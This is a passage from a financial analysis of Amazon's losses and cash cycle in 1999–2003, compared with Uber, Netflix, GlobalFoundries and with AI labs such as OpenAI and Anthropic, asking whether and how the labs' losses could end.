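| 1997 | 148 | 19.5% | −31 | +1 | 38 |
| 1998 | 610 | 21.9% | −125 | +31 | 162 |
| 1999 | 1,640 | 17.7% | −720 | −91 | 882 |
| 2000 | 2,762 | 23.7% | −1,411 | −130 | 2,293 |
| 2001 | 3,122 | 25.6% | −567 | −120 | 2,861 |
| 2002 | 3,933 | 25.2% | −149 | +174 | 3,010 |
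| 2003 | 5,264 | 23.9% | +35 | +392 | 2,974 |

Amazon's accumulated deficit peaked at $3.0 billion in 2002, less than a third of OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter of 2026. From 1999 to 2001 Amazon lost $2.7 billion, but its operations used only $341 million in cash. The difference arose because much of the loss came from buying other companies, and because suppliers were in effect lending Amazon money.

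### Where the money went

Amazon expanded fastest in 1999. It had added music, video and websites for Britain and Germany in 1998, and it now began selling toys, electronics, software, video games and home improvement products. It had two US warehouses and opened six more, along with new ones in Britain and Germany. Spending on buildings and equipment rose from $28 million to $287 million, and advertising from $60 million to $141 million. Amazon also paid $370 million in cash and $774 million in its own shares for other companies and stakes in internet start-ups.

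These purchases explain most of the record loss in 2000.

| Amazon's loss in 2000 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Operating loss before the items below | −317 |
| Interest and similar costs, net | −100 |
| Writing off the price of acquired companies | −322 |
| Further write-downs, mostly of the same companies | −200 |
| Losses on stakes in other companies | −447 |
| Pay in shares | −25 |
| Net loss | −1,411 |

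The last four items add up to $994 million, or 70% of the loss. From 1999 to 2001, such items made up $1.7 billion of the $2.7 billion in total losses.

Amazon didn't pay most of this money out in the year it reported the loss, but the loss was real for its shareholders, who had given up part of the company for businesses that turned out to be worth much less. Amazon put $60 million into Kozmo.com, a home delivery service, and recovered none of it. It also held stakes in Pets.com and Living.com, which closed. A large part of Amazon's losses came from buying and investing in other dot-com companies at the top of the market, and a smaller part came from building the business that survived.

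### What Amazon earned on a sale

In 2001 Amazon spent about $74 on goods and delivery for every $100 of sales, so its gross margin was 26%, somewhat higher than the 21% that Lee gives. Gross margin left out the cost of running warehouses, packing orders and answering customers. These costs rise with the number of orders, so the third row of the next table better measures what a sale contributed. Some columns differ by ten cents because of rounding.

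| Dollars per $100 of sales | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods and delivery | 82.3 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| Warehouses and customer service | 14.5 | 15.0 | 12.0 |
| Left after serving the customer | 3.3 | 8.7 | 13.6 |
| Marketing | 10.7 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Technology and website content | 9.7 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| Administration | 4.3 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Operating loss before acquisitions and similar items | −21.5 | −11.5 | −1.4 |

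In 1999 Amazon had about $3 left from every $100 of sales to cover $406 million of marketing, technology and administration. At that rate it would have needed sales of about $12.5 billion to break even, more than seven times its actual sales. By 2001 it kept almost $14 of every $100, and its break-even point had fallen to about $3.5 billion, against actual sales of $3.1 billion. Growth alone would not have ended the losses in any reasonable time, so Amazon also had to buy more cheaply, split fewer orders into several parcels and run its warehouses more efficiently.

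Amazon's newest products did worst. In 1999, it sold electronics, tools and kitchen goods for less than they cost, at a gross margin of −13%, and the margin reached +14% only in 2001. The US book business did much better, making a profit in the last quarter of 1999, excluding the cost of acquisitions and similar items.

Amazon also added less cost for each extra dollar of sales after 1999. Calculated the same way as the last row of the table, the figure was $1.28 in 1999, about the same as OpenAI's $1.24 in the third quarter of 2026. It fell to 97 cents in 2000 and 25 cents in 2001.

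MoviePass spent more than twice as much on tickets as it collected from subscribers, so it had nothing left to cover its other costs. Lee notes that it bought the tickets at full retail price, so it gained nothing from buying in bulk. Doubling its subscribers would have doubled the gap. MoviePass needed a different price or product, whereas Amazon in 1999 needed better margins and more sales.

### How growth brought in cash

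Amazon's customers paid by credit card when they ordered, and Amazon paid its suppliers weeks later. In 2003 it turned over its stock 18 times, so goods spent about 20 days in its warehouses. It paid for them after about 50 days.

Suppose a shop receives $75 worth of goods today, sells them for $100 on day 20, and pays the supplier on day 50. For the 30 days in between, it can use the $75 it owes the supplier for other things. If it does the same every day, it will eventually have 30 of these payments in hand at any time, or $2,250.

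If the shop's daily sales double, the amount it holds rises to $4,500, a gain of $2,250 in cash even if it makes no profit after paying its staff and rent. If sales then stay level, it gains nothing more, and if they fall back, it has to pay out the extra $2,250. If suppliers started asking for payment on day 20, the shop would have to pay out the whole $4,500 as the old bills came due.

Amazon's accounts follow this pattern. The third row of the table is cash from changes in working capital, which is what a company has or is owed, minus what it owes, all in the short term.

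| $ million | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 169% | 68% | 13% |
| Cash used by operations before working capital | 315 | 308 | 156 |
| Cash brought in by working capital | 224 | 178 | 36 |
| Cash used by operations | 91 | 130 | 120 |

In 1999, suppliers and other creditors covered 71% of the cash that Amazon's operations would otherwise have used. In 2001, after growth had slowed, they covered 23%. Amazon halved its cash use before this credit that year, but the cash it actually used barely fell.

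The cycle also made Amazon look richer in December than it was, because customers paid for their Christmas shopping in the fourth quarter and Amazon paid its suppliers in the first quarter of the next year. Operations brought in $248 million in cash in the last quarter of 2000 and used $407 million in the following quarter.

### The squeeze of 2000 and 2001

In February 2000, about three weeks before the Nasdaq index peaked, Amazon sold convertible bonds worth about $681 million. In June Ravi Suria, who analysed convertible bonds at Lehman Brothers, warned investors to avoid Amazon's bonds. He calculated that Amazon had raised 95 cents from investors for every dollar of goods it had sold over 13 quarters. *Street eyes Amazon's credit* (Richtmyer, 2000) reported that the shares fell 19% that day and one of the bonds dropped from $75 to $58. J. Curtis Shambaugh, a strategist at another bank,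 said of Amazon's managers, "If they lose that access to the market, they run out of money."

An Amazon spokesman called Suria's report "pure hogwash" and promised positive cash flow over the rest of the year. According to Computerworld (2000), Bezos admitted that Amazon was "a famously unprofitable company" but denied that it would run out of cash. The spokesman's forecast proved correct. After using $320 million in cash in the first quarter, operations generated $190 million over the last three.

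Suria wrote in July that Amazon might already have gone out of business without the February bond sale, according to Knowledge at Wharton. That was probably too strong, because Amazon had $908 million in cash and securities at the end of June and would still have had a little over $200 million without the bonds. The following winter would have been much more dangerous. Without the bonds, Amazon would have ended 2000 with about $420 million instead of $1.1 billion, and its operations used $407 million of cash in the next three months.

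Suria, Tung and Kim (2001), in *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues*, argued that even the $1.1 billion was misleading, because Amazon owed $975 million in the short term. Its working capital had fallen from $703 million after the bond sale to $386 million. They expected it to drop below about $100 million by the middle of 2001, at which point suppliers would become nervous and ask for earlier payment. They noted that healthy retailers can also run on their suppliers' money, but those retailers make a profit on their sales and can borrow from banks in a bad month. Amazon had no bank credit line.

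They forecast that Amazon would have $125 million in cash and securities at the end of 2001, but it had $997 million. They had assumed that suppliers would cut Amazon's credit, so that it would owe them only $255 million, but it owed them $445 million. Amazon also turned over its inventory faster than before and sold shares to the internet company America Online. Judging by its quarterly cash flows, its cash and securities were lowest in September, at around $600 million.

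Some suppliers reacted as Lehman's analysts had feared. In the Los Angeles Times' *Long Amazon.com Tale Still Written in Red Ink*, an executive at an electronics company said that Amazon had paid late for about a year and that he had cut his shipments to it by 90%. If many others had done the same, Amazon would have had to repay what it owed suppliers when it could hardly borrow.

Amazon began cutting back in January 2001, when it eliminated 1,300 jobs, 15% of its workforce, and said it would stop selling unprofitable items (Los Angeles Times, 2001). It closed a Georgia warehouse that it had opened only in 1999, and it left its Seattle warehouse unused over the Christmas season. Spending on buildings and equipment fell to $50 million, about a sixth of the 1999 level. Warehouse and customer service costs fell by $40 million even though Amazon shipped more goods.

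Amazon reported its first net profit, $5 million, in the fourth quarter of 2001. It would have made a loss without a currency gain on its euro bonds, and the company warned investors against reading much into the result. Its operating profit before acquisition costs and similar items, $59 million, was better evidence of profitability, but the quarter included Christmas, and Amazon expected a small loss or break-even in the next one. In 2002, operations brought in cash over a full year for the first time since 1998. The first annual net profit, $35 million in 2003, also depended on a currency gain, this time on loans between Amazon's subsidiaries.

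### Whether Amazon could have stopped losing money earlier

Amazon's managers had some control over the losses. Once they stopped expanding, the operating loss before acquisition costs fell from $317 million to $45 million in a year, while the number of customers rose from 20 million to 25 million. Bezos opened his shareholder letter for 2000 with "Ouch" because the shares had fallen by more than 80%, but he pointed out that the operating loss had shrunk from 26% of sales to 6% between the fourth quarters of 1999 and 2000.

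Amazon's strategy worked because the warehouses, website and customer habits it had built kept their value after it stopped adding to them. By contrast, the lab in the harvest example loses half its gross profit every six months after it stops training.

Stopping its expansion still cost Amazon a lot. Revenue growth fell from 68% to 13%, and US sales of books, music and video shrank by 1%. Those older lines were profitable but no longer growing, while electronics sales rose 56% in the first quarter of 2001 but the business lost $46 million. Amazon had to pay $139 million in bond interest that year regardless of how many warehouses it closed, and it still owed $121 million in rent and other lease payments on things it no longer used. Stopping also took time, and Bezos wrote that the company had spent almost two years on little except lowering its costs.

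The 1999 figures are also evidence that Amazon could not have made a profit whenever it wanted. With only $3 left from each $100 of sales, it would have had to drop its newest products or sharply cut its spending on marketing and technology. It might have done better if it had remained a bookseller, but it would have been a much smaller company.

Amazon also survived when many similar companies did not. Pets.com, eToys and the grocery delivery company Webvan told investors similar stories about growth and went out of business. Amazon's own managers, who knew the trade as well as anyone, invested in several companies in this group. In July 2001, 16 of the 31 analysts who followed Amazon recommended buying its shares, while others expected it to go bankrupt. At that point, nobody could have told from its income statement whether it would survive.

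### The years of almost no profit

Amazon lost money every year through 2002 and made its first annual profit nine years after Bezos founded it. It reported earning $347 million in the last quarter of 2004, though $244 million of that came from recording the value of tax savings on its old losses. It made small annual losses again in 2012 and 2014. Many people mistakenly believe that Amazon lost money for much longer. Mitch Lowe, MoviePass's chief executive, defended his company's losses by saying, "Remember Amazon, for what, 20 plus years, lost billions and billions of dollars."

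The belief probably comes from those later years, when sales grew quickly and profit stayed close to zero. In 2013 the journalist Matthew Yglesias joked that Amazon was a charity run by investors for consumers. Wei (2013) replied in *Amazon and the "profitless business model" fallacy* that the company made money on nearly everything it sold and spent the proceeds on warehouses for a larger business. Wei had worked at Amazon from 1997 to 2004 and still owned some of its shares. He compared two lemonade stands. One spends $2 to make each glass and sells it for $1, so it has no viable business. The other spends $1 to make each glass, sells it for $2, and uses all of its profit to open more stands. Wei wrote that investors might reasonably worry that the second owner is opening too many stands, but that this is a separate question from whether the lemonade makes money.

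The comparison with the two stands fits MoviePass and the Amazon of 2013 well, but it fits the Amazon of 1999 less well because Amazon was then borrowing money to expand operations that barely covered their costs.

In *Why Amazon Has No Profits (And Why It Works)*, Evans (2014) tested the argument against Amazon's cash flow. Over the previous twelve months, Amazon's operations had generated more than $5 billion in cash, and the company had spent nearly all of it on warehouses and data centers. If it had spent the same share of its sales on them as in 2009, it would have kept about $3 billion more. Evans described Amazon as dozens of small businesses of different ages, with the older ones paying for the new ones. He also noted that other sellers accounted for about 40% of the items sold on Amazon's site. They set their own prices and paid Amazon a fee, so Amazon couldn't have been growing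 simply by selling below cost.

Evans saw one serious risk to his argument. If Amazon needed ever more warehouse space just to keep its existing sales, the spending was a running cost, which is roughly what Zitron says about training. Evans thought this unlikely because the cost of handling orders had not risen as a share of sales, but he could not rule it out, since in 2010 Amazon had stopped publishing separate figures for warehouses and data centers. Some of the $5 billion came from the cash cycle and would have shrunk if growth had stopped.

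Even so, the company was in a far safer position than in 2000. It could pay for its expansion out of its own operations, and if investors had lost interest, it could have slowed down without needing outside funding.

Part of the spending went to Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other companies. Andy Jassy, who now runs Amazon, recalls in a letter to shareholders that the service's rapid growth held down free cash flow, the cash left after spending on equipment. At a planning meeting in 2014, a senior manager asked, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?" According to Amazon, the service's revenue grew from $4.6 billion that year to $108 billion in 2024, when the whole company's operating profit was $68.6 billion. Evans had called the cloud business a black box. Investors couldn't see its costs, so those who accepted Amazon's low profits in 2014 were trusting its managers.

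## Uber, Netflix and chipmakers compared with AI labs

Amazon is the best-known precedent for the AI labs, and it survived its losses because it could stop expanding and still keep what it had built. Axios compared the labs' low prices with those Uber once charged, while the costs of Netflix and the makers of advanced chips look more like a lab's. These companies' losses ended in different ways, so a forecast for OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the precedent chosen.

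### How the losses compare in size

Late in 2025, Deutsche Bank projected that OpenAI would use up $143 billion of cash between 2024 and 2029 before it made a profit. The bank's analysts wrote that no start-up had ever lost close to that much. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization* compared the projection with its own estimates for earlier companies. *The Burn Rate Hall of Fame*, by R&D World journalist Buntz, made a similar ranking.

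| | Cash used, EMARKETER | Total, Buntz | Years from founding to first annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $1 billion | $3 billion (net losses) | 9 |
| Tesla | $9 billion | $10 billion (cash) | 17 |
| Uber | $18 billion | $31.7 billion (net losses) | 14 |
| WeWork | – | $20.7 billion (net losses) | Bankrupt in 2023 |
| OpenAI | $143 billion by 2029 (Deutsche Bank) | $115 billion by 2029 (cash) | – |

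Buntz's column mixes net losses with cash figures, which can be very different. Uber's net losses were much larger than its cash use because they included share-based pay and declines in the value of its investments. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 was $38.5 billion, or about $8 billion excluding paper losses, share-based pay and computing covered by Microsoft credits, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026).

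Deutsche Bank expected OpenAI to use eight times as much cash as Uber, but relative to revenue, OpenAI's cash use in 2025 was about twice Uber's in 2019. Counting purchases of buildings and equipment, Uber used cash equal to 35% of its revenue that year, or 26% without a one-time transfer of insurance collateral. Amazon used 23% in 1999. Axios puts OpenAI's cash use for 2025 at $8 billion to $9 billion, which is 61% to 69% of its revenue.

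HSBC was more pessimistic than Deutsche Bank. In November 2025, its analysts expected OpenAI to still be unprofitable in 2030, even with 44% of the world's adults as users, and to need at least another $207 billion for computing, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, in early 2026, which is nearly as much as Deutsche Bank's projected shortfall. It had announced up to $1.4 trillion of computing deals over eight years, but Gadget Review's *OpenAI's $34 Billion Burn* reports that it has cut its plans to roughly $600 billion by 2030. Some of that cut may only reflect the shorter period. But its adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters of 2026 total $21.0 billion, as much as its operating loss for all of 2025. In October it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month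 before.

In November 2025 Anthropic expected to burn cash worth about a third of its revenue in 2026, according to Fortune (2025), but it roughly broke even in cash in the first half of 2026. If a forecast can be that far off within months, one that runs to 2029 is a poor guide to how the losses will end. The earlier companies are more useful for comparing what they spent the money on and whether they could stop spending it.

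### Uber's losses were mostly optional

Uber spent heavily to make rides cheap. Uber (2019) explained in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it felt compelled to match or exceed its rivals' subsidies. In some places, a driver's share of the fare plus bonuses came to more than the rider paid. In 2019, Uber paid some drivers $1.1 billion more than it earned from them.

An Uber discount lasts for one trip, and riders can easily switch to another app. During a boycott in January 2017, hundreds of thousands of people stopped using Uber within days.

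The rest of the money went into new places and new services. Uber operated in more than 60 countries by the end of 2018, and that year it spent $457 million on research into self-driving cars and similar technology. It had already left China, Russia and Southeast Asia to local rivals in return for stakes in them. Gains from such deals gave Uber a net profit of $1.0 billion in 2018 despite an operating loss of $3.0 billion. Anthropic's paper losses in 2026 had the opposite effect, making its net result look worse.

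Uber's largest operating loss was $8.6 billion in 2019, on revenue of $14.1 billion. Of that loss, $3.6 billion was stock compensation that Uber had promised earlier and had to record when it went public. Uber's adjusted fourth-quarter results, which exclude stock compensation, show where the rest came from.

| Last quarter of 2019 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Rides | +742 |
| Food delivery | −461 |
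| Self-driving and other technology | −130 |
| Bikes, scooters and other new projects | −67 |
| Freight | −55 |
| Head office and shared technology | −644 |
| Total | −615 |

Uber's rides business already earned $98 million more than its head office cost, so Uber could have stopped everything else and roughly broken even on this measure. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that "the era of growth at all costs is over," and Uber sold its food delivery business in India. Later in 2020 it sold its bikes and scooters, and then its self-driving unit, according to NPR's *After Once Touting Self-Driving Cars, Uber Sells Unit* (2020). It kept the rest of food delivery, which was earning $476 million a quarter by the end of 2023.

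Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, earning $1.1 billion on revenue of $37.3 billion, according to the company's results for that year. By then it had accumulated $32.8 billion of losses, including $7.0 billion in 2022 from falls in the value of its stakes in other companies. In February 2024 it said it would buy back up to $7 billion of its shares, according to Fortune (2024).

Uber's revenue grew 2.6-fold between 2019 and 2023, while its sales and marketing spending fell from 33% of revenue to 12%, partly because it changed how it classified discounts. Its research spending, excluding pay in shares, was $1.9 billion in both years.

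The comparison with AI labs breaks down at that last figure. Uber could handle 2.6 times as much business on a flat research budget because its app stays useful when a rival improves its own. A lab has few costs it can choose to cut. OpenAI spent $5.7 billion on sales and marketing in 2025, or 44% of its revenue. Cutting that to Uber's 12% would have saved about $4.1 billion, a fifth of its operating loss. OpenAI's research cost $19.2 billion, more than its revenue.

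The comparison with Uber also understates how profitable a lab could become. Uber's direct costs, mostly for drivers and insurance, still took 60% of its revenue in 2023, while Anthropic's took 15% in the first half of 2026. A lab that did bring its research spending under control could therefore earn far more on each sale than Uber does.

### Netflix never stopped buying

Netflix is closer to a lab because it couldn't stop spending on new shows for long. Subscribers who have watched everything they want will cancel unless something new arrives. A series also costs the same to make however many people watch it, just as a model costs the same to train however many people use it.

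Netflix spreads the cost of a series over the years in which it expects people to watch it, so it can report a profit while more money goes out than comes in. In the first half of 2021 it paid $8 billion for programmes, 1.4 times what it charged against profit, according to its *Q2 21 Shareholder Letter* (2021). The charge was therefore about $5.7 billion, and the other $2.3 billion had been spent but not yet recorded as a cost. A lab that records its research as a cost immediately cannot delay the charge in this way.

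In 2019 Netflix spent $3.3 billion more cash than it took in, about 16% of its revenue, and covered the gap mostly by borrowing. In 2020 it took in $1.9 billion more than it spent, according to S&P Global. That was partly because the pandemic had delayed filming. Even with filming under way again, Netflix expected to break even in 2021 and said it no longer needed outside money for its daily operations. It planned to spend close to $20 billion on new programmes that year, according to Fortune (2021).

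Netflix reached this point without cutting its programme budget, because its revenue only had to grow a little faster than its costs. Suppose a streaming service takes in $100 million a year and spends $110 million. If revenue grows 15% a year and costs grow 10%, the loss shrinks to about $6 million in the first year and $1 million in the second. In the third year the service makes a profit of about $6 million, even though its costs have risen by a third. If both had grown 15% a year, it would have lost about $15 million that year.

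Netflix still works this way. Its *Q4 25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) forecasts that in 2026 revenue will grow 12% to 14% and programme expenses about 10%. Netflix's operating margin was 29.5% in 2025. A company can therefore become very profitable even if it must spend heavily every year, which supports Amodei's view over Zitron's.

The gap between OpenAI's costs and revenue is far wider than Netflix's was. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had adjusted costs of about $20.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. Costs grew 24% that quarter and revenue grew 49%. If both kept growing at those rates, they would meet about four quarters later, at roughly $50 billion a quarter each. That is possible, but it would require revenue to grow fivefold in a year. Netflix had a gap of 16%, which it could close by growing revenue a few percentage points faster than costs.

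Netflix also owns the series it buys, so nobody else can stream them without permission, and people watch old ones for years. A lab's rivals can match its best model within months without its permission. If any studio could legally release a near copy of each Netflix hit six months later, Netflix would have to spend much more to keep the same subscribers.

### A chipmaker that left the race

Like AI labs, makers of advanced chips have to keep spending to keep up with rivals. Every few years the industry moves to a new generation of manufacturing, labeled in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Each generation requires new research and a more expensive factory. GlobalFoundries, which makes chips that other companies design, stopped competing to develop newer generations in August 2018.

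GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7nm process in 2018 for financial reasons. Its chief technology officer, Gary Patton, said in an interview for *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development* (Shilov and Cutress, 2018) that the process had no technical problems, and the company was due to complete its first customers' 7nm designs within months. But its owner, the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, had put in well over $20 billion in ten years, and GlobalFoundries had not made a profit under its previous chief executive. Competing in the new generation would have taken another $10 billion to $15 billion, around twice the company's 2017 revenue of $6.2 billion.

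GlobalFoundries was also too small. It had one advanced factory, able to start 60,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips). If a generation costs $5 billion to develop and sells for four years, a factory of that size makes 2.9 million wafers, and development adds about $1,700 to the cost of each. For a rival with four such factories, development adds only about $430 a wafer, so it can charge less. A lab with a quarter of its rival's customers has the same disadvantage when it trains a model of equal quality.

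Shilov and Cutress give another reason why the company couldn't develop 7nm and then stop. Customers would have asked for 5nm and 3nm next, and a supplier can't expect them to commit if it says it is about to quit. The same probably applies to AI. A business that builds its software around Claude expects better versions later, so it might start leaving as soon as Anthropic announced an end to training, even before a rival released a better model. In that case, a lab that stopped would collect less than the harvest calculation suggests.

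GlobalFoundries kept its factories and moved its engineers to improving its 14nm and 12nm processes for radio chips, low-power devices and other specialized uses (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks job losses, recorded about 900 cuts. GlobalFoundries listed its shares in 2021 and made an annual profit in 2022. In *And Then There Were Three*, McLellan (2018) counted only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as still making the most advanced chips.

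Its retreat worked because old generations of chips stay useful. The company's announcement quoted an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who predicted that 14nm and older processes would matter to the industry for many years. A car's radio chip doesn't need the newest process, and a competitor must build a factory before making one. A lab that fell back to older models would compete with open-weight ones, which competitors could offer without building a factory.

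The chip industry also gives some support to Amodei's expectation that a few labs will share the market profitably. *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation. Its projected Q2 revenue was $10.9B* (Buntz, 2026) lists TSMC among the companies that have clearly profited from AI. But TSMC's profits did not help the owner of GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker.

### The five companies side by side

The table uses operating losses for Amazon, Uber and OpenAI. Netflix's figure is cash, and GlobalFoundries' is the average yearly amount its owner put in, because neither has a comparable loss.

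| | Amazon | Uber | Netflix | GlobalFoundries | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest yearly loss | $0.9 billion (2000) | $8.6 billion (2019) | $3.3 billion (2019) | Over $2 billion | $20.9 billion (2025) |
| Share of revenue | 31% | 61% | 16% | About a third | 160% |
| Life of what it bought | Years (warehouses) | One trip (discounts), years (new services) | Years (programmes) | A decade or more (factories) | Months (models) |
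| Fixed commitments | Bond interest and leases | $5.7 billion of long-term debt | Debt and programmes already ordered | Factories and supply contracts | Reportedly about $600 billion of computing by 2030 |
| Power to stop | High, but it took two years | High | Low, though it could slow down | Could stop advancing and keep its factories | Low while rivals continue |
| Source of funds | Bonds, shares and suppliers' credit | Private investors, then a listing | Mostly borrowing | One state investor | Private investors and suppliers |

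OpenAI has the worst entry in most rows. Its models lose value within months, faster than anything else in the table except Uber's discounts, and it has the largest fixed commitments relative to revenue. One advantage the table leaves out is OpenAI's faster growth. Its revenue rose 3.5-fold in 2025, whereas Uber's rose 26% in 2019.

Anthropic's operating loss fell from 176% of revenue in 2025 to 4% in the first half of 2026, so it has already closed most of the gap that Netflix and Uber took years to close. But its purchases are as short-lived as OpenAI's, and its commitments are larger.

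Share prices give some idea of which precedent investors have in mind. Buntz calculates that Uber listed at 7.3 times its previous year's revenue and Amazon at 27.8 times. Anthropic's opening price in November 2026 was about 435 times its 2025 revenue, or 29 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Amazon's revenue grew ninefold in the year it listed, so its first public shareholders paid only about three times that year's sales. Anthropic's investors are paying for a better outcome than Uber's, and that outcome has to last longer than any of the company's models.

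### Rivals whose parents pay

Uber's price war eased after investors across the industry began to ask for profits, but some of the AI labs' rivals don't depend on outside investors. Google's parent, Alphabet, spent $61.1 billion on research and development in 2025, about three times as much as OpenAI, although that figure covers all of Alphabet's businesses. When Google released a well-reviewed version of Gemini that November, Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other projects to improve ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2025).

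A company like Google may also get more out of winning. A better model brings in AI revenue and protects the search advertising that pays for it. The raffle formula can allow for this by giving each rival its own value for the prize. If the independent lab values the market at V₁ and its rival values it at V₂, the lab wins V₁/(V₁ + V₂) of it and spends

x₁ = V₁²V₂/(V₁ + V₂)².

In the earlier example, two labs each valued the market at $100 billion, spent $25 billion on training and made a $25 billion profit. If one of them instead values the market at $200 billion because of its search business, it spends $44.4 billion. The other, an independent lab, spends $22.2 billion, wins only a third of the market and makes an $11.1 billion profit. Its training spending falls by about 11%, while its profit falls by more than half.

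A parent company can also lose patience, as Mubadala did with GlobalFoundries. Mubadala's chief executive told Bloomberg in 2018 that he wanted its investments to start producing money instead of just accumulating. Alphabet has been more patient with its cloud business, which EMARKETER says became profitable in 2023, three years after Alphabet first reported the unit's results separately. Alphabet also has more reason to be patient with AI, because it could lose search business if it fell behind, while Mubadala had no comparable business at risk if GlobalFoundries did.

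Alphabet has another advantage because it owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing. If customers leave Gemini for Claude, Google gets some of the money back through its cloud contract and its shares, while Anthropic gets nothing when customers move the other way. Uber faced a similar problem, and warned in its prospectus that two of its shareholders, SoftBank and Alphabet, had also invested in its competitors.

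For now, the independent labs can raise enough to keep up. Buntz notes that Anthropic's two funding rounds in the first half of 2026 brought in $95 billion, roughly what Alphabet and Microsoft together spend on research in a year. Alphabet's other businesses cover its research budget every year, but Anthropic has to get its next $95 billion from customers or investors.
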